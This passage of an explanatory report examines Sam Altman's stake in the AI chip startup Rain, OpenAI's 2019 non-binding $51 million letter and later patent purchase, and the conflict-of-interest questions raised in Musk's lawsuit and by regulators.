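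Rain was slow to produce anything OpenAI could buy. WIRED revealed the letter in December 2023, and OpenAI said that month that it had not proceeded with the purchase. DCD, a data centre trade publication, reported that Rain hoped to ship its first chips in October 2024.

The two companies talked again in 2025, when Rain was struggling to raise money. *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition*, published by The Information in August 2026, gives the fullest account and relies on unnamed people. Rain dealt with OpenAI staff including Richard Ho, then head of hardware. Ho told Rain's executives that he was not interested in its intellectual property, which ruled out an acquisition, but that he might want to hire its people. The executives were then told to list every employee in a spreadsheet, rank them and describe their strengths and weaknesses.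 OpenAI did not pursue the hires. A few months after Rain's layoffs in June 2025, OpenAI bought a number of its patents for an unknown price, so reports that it acquired Rain itself are wrong.

### The case against Altman

Altman owned part of Rain and ran OpenAI, its customer. Money that OpenAI spent at Rain would have made his shares more valuable, and he would have borne almost none of the cost, because he has no direct equity in OpenAI. Ten state attorneys general made a more general version of this argument in May 2026, writing that "his personal financial interests have only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance", as Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. A chief executive with a large stake in OpenAI would lose money if it overpaid a supplier, but Altman could gain if it overpaid Rain.

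Altman could also gain without OpenAI buying any chips. Rain told potential investors about both his investment and the letter. A startup with nothing to sell has few ways to prove that customers want its product, so a $51 million letter from a leading AI laboratory is valuable. Investors might have taken the letter and Altman's investment as separate endorsements, even though he led the laboratory.

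Altman reportedly pitched Rain to OpenAI's investors in late 2024, which raises a similar problem. An investor hoping for a place in OpenAI's next funding round might find it awkward to turn down its chief executive.

The most damaging claim, that Altman wanted OpenAI to rescue his investment in Rain, is one unnamed source's account of his motive. If it is true, Altman wanted to use OpenAI's money for his own benefit. But the claim is hard to reconcile with how little OpenAI did for Rain.

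### The defence

Altman's known investment in Rain was small for him, so it gave him only a weak motive to misdirect OpenAI's spending. He also made it before he became OpenAI's chief executive, although he was already its co-chairman.

The letter did not bind OpenAI, and the pilot condition meant OpenAI would pay only for chips that worked. If the chips had worked as Rain promised, OpenAI would have got much cheaper computing, which it badly needed. Its engineers could have had good reasons to sign such a letter with any promising chipmaker.

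The events of 2025 are the best evidence in Altman's defence. By then, the $3 million bridge loan that Rain reportedly sought would have been a trivial sum for OpenAI. An employee of Altman's turned down the acquisition, OpenAI declined to hire Rain's staff, and Rain collapsed, so if Altman did try to get OpenAI to save his investment, he failed.

This is weaker evidence about 2019, when OpenAI was much smaller and had no head of hardware who could refuse. A decision can also be improper even if nothing comes of it. Still, critics who believe that Altman routinely steers OpenAI's money to his own companies have to explain why he didn't do it here, when it would have cost little.

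### Altman's part in the 2019 letter

The only direct allegation that Altman arranged the letter comes from Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and sued it in 2024. In his *First Amended Complaint* (2024), Musk alleged that Altman "caused OpenAI to sign a $51 million AI chip deal" with Rain. The letter was non-binding, so "deal" overstates it. Musk made the allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a client believes but does not know first-hand, and cited no document or witness to support it.

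OpenAI (2025) answered "Denied" on behalf of itself and Altman, without specifying which part of the allegation was wrong. The defendants may have meant that Altman did not cause the letter, that it was not a deal, or that his interest in Rain was not significant. They gave the same one-word answer to an allegation that OpenAI was negotiating to buy electricity from Helion, in which Altman had a "massive stake". Altman's testimony a year later confirmed both the large stake and a 2024 power agreement. The defendants may have denied the Helion allegation because of some detail in its wording, and they may have done the same with the Rain allegation.

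The month OpenAI signed the letter is not public, but Altman was probably already chief executive by then, and he was on the board in any case. He very likely knew about the letter. A $51 million purchase would have been large for OpenAI, whose main funding that year was $1 billion from Microsoft.

Even if Altman knew about the letter, he may not have arranged it. Scott Gray, an OpenAI research engineer who invested in Rain at some point, could also have made the introduction. Nobody has said publicly who proposed, negotiated or signed the letter.

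### What Altman means by recusal

When asked about conflicts of interest, Altman generally answers that he recuses himself from decisions about companies in which he has a stake. GeekWire reported that when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo cross-examined him on 12 May 2026, Altman said his recusal over Helion covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

This is a narrow definition of recusal. Altman had brought Helion to the board himself and, by his own testimony, vouched for it as a good deal. He apparently regarded neither as a breach. But someone who chooses which company the board considers, and recommends it, can greatly influence the outcome without voting.

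Altman played an even larger part in OpenAI's $200 million data deal with Reddit in 2024, which he helped negotiate while he owned a large stake in Reddit. Molo called this an "obvious conflict". Altman replied that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter, which had arisen from mediation under threat of legal action. He said that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms. Reuters quoted him calling the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". Many people would not call it a recusal when the conflicted person takes part in the negotiation, though requiring the board to approve the terms is a real safeguard.

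None of the reported testimony was about Rain. Even if Altman said he had recused himself from the 2019 letter, his definition of recusal would still allow him to have introduced Rain to OpenAI and recommended its chips. A useful answer would have to include who first suggested Rain and whether Altman discussed it with the people who decided.

### What OpenAI's board knew

Musk also alleged that Altman had lied to OpenAI's board about his holdings to hide his conflicts. The defendants denied this too, again without detail.

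There is better evidence that some directors felt uninformed. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but did not mention his investments. The House Oversight Committee later cited Wall Street Journal reporting that directors had worried about how little they knew of his investments. Without fuller disclosure, they reportedly could not tell how he might benefit from deals he pursued for OpenAI. Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and that he regretted the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial.

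His investments therefore seem to have contributed to his dismissal, but nothing on record shows that his investment in Rain did. WIRED reported on the letter about two weeks after the dismissal, which makes it easy to connect the two.

By contrast, Bret Taylor, who became chairman of the board after Altman's return, testified in court that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies. Taylor had good reason to know what Altman told the board from late 2023 onwards, but he was not a director in 2019 and could not say from experience what Altman disclosed then.

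Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley could probably say whether Altman told the board about his investment in Rain. According to Musk's complaint, both were directors in 2019 and when Altman was dismissed. Neither is known to have commented on the question. Directors could have read about the investment in Rain's press release from February 2022, but that was about three years after OpenAI signed the letter, and Altman would still have needed to tell the board himself.

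### Whether the letter was worth anything to him

The two sides could agree on the facts about the letter and still disagree about whether it benefited Altman. OpenAI never paid for a chip, so Altman received nothing from OpenAI under the letter. But if it helped Rain raise money at a higher valuation, it would have made existing shares look more valuable.

If the letter accounted for 10% of the $90 million at which investors valued Rain before its Series A in 2022, it would have added $9 million to the company's value, and an investor who owned 5% would have been $450,000 better off on paper. Both percentages are invented. No investor has said publicly that the letter affected the price, and it isn't clear whether the Series A investors saw it.

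The letter may have mattered less later. Epic Venture Partners invested in May 2024, after OpenAI had said that it had not proceeded, so Epic was presumably not relying on the letter. An investor who saw it before December 2023 may have taken it more seriously, especially if they didn't know how much depended on the pilot.

The letter probably had some value to Rain, since a company has little reason to show investors something it thinks is worthless. Altman's share of that value was probably small, and he would have kept it only by selling his shares before Rain failed. There is no sign that he did. But whether he had a conflict depends on his position in 2019, when he could still expect to gain from both the letter and the purchase that might follow.

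### The patent purchase

The patents have received much less attention than the letter, but they are the only thing OpenAI is known to have paid Rain for. When OpenAI bought them, Altman had been chief executive for more than six years, and the board had set up an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers, including him. If he still owned his shares, the committee should have reviewed the purchase. It is not known whether it did, who approved the purchase, or what part, if any, Altman played in it.

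OpenAI may have changed its mind about buying the intellectual property as a favor, to return a little money to Rain's backers. It may also have seen an ordinary bargain. Patents from a failed company are often cheap, and OpenAI was developing its own chips, so it had reason to keep patents on AI hardware away from anyone who might sue.

The ordinary explanation seems more likely, partly because the purchase was a poor way to help Altman. Creditors and other investors were also owed money, so even a price of several million dollars might have left him almost nothing. Still, he should have stayed out of the decision. OpenAI could easily settle the matter by publishing the price and who approved the purchase.

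### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI won the lawsuit on 18 May 2026 because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not clear Altman of having a conflict of interest over Rain or anything else. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives the same reason for the verdict. The advisory jury took less than two hours, according to KTVU. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he planned to appeal.

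The Rain allegation was never close to being decided. Musk's complaint contained 26 claims, including a separate one about self-dealing. Fortune (2026) reported that shortly before the trial, the judge granted Musk's request to narrow the case to two claims. These were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and they were mainly about OpenAI's change from a charity to a profit-making business. Molo used Altman's investments to argue that Altman had enriched himself, but the jury concluded that Musk had sued too late, so it did not need to decide whether that was true.

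### The official inquiries and OpenAI's share offering

The House Oversight Committee's request for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies may be more useful on Rain than the lawsuit was, because it goes back to 2015. The request also covered documents about the audit committee and set a deadline of 22 May 2026. The policy in force in 2019 would show whether Altman had to declare his stake in Rain and who was supposed to approve a deal with it.

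The ten attorneys general, led by Montana's, wrote to the SEC, which reviews the documents a company files before selling shares to the public. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They wanted OpenAI to disclose conflicts, material relationships and transactions with its executives. They also argued that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares once these entered the main funds, as Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reported. The SEC declined to comment.

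All ten are Republicans, and James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House committee, had supported Musk's work for the government. Critics of Musk say that he and other rivals are trying to turn regulators against OpenAI. But EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, also asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks, as the coalition described in Fortune (2026). In May it had asked California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, as Lia Russell reported in the Sacramento Bee. None of the officials involved is known to have published a finding about Rain.

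OpenAI's offering documents could provide new facts, but Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the June 2026 draft is confidential and that the company had not yet decided when to go public. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of deals with related parties, such as large investors, executives and companies connected to them.

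Some of the draft has leaked. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese article that retells reporting by The Information and the Wall Street Journal, attributed 45% of OpenAI's first-quarter spending to related parties. Much of that money went to investors that also supply computing power, such as Microsoft, rather than to Altman's companies. A few patents from Rain would make up very little of the total.

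Even a complete public prospectus might not mention Rain. American rules generally require a company going public to describe related-party transactions of more than $120,000 from its last three financial years and the current one. The 2019 letter is too old to be covered, though the patent purchase is recent enough. But the rules make an exception when an executive's only interest in the other company is a shareholding of less than 10%. Altman may well have owned less than that by 2025, after Rain had sold new shares to other investors. If so, OpenAI could omit the purchase without breaking the rules.
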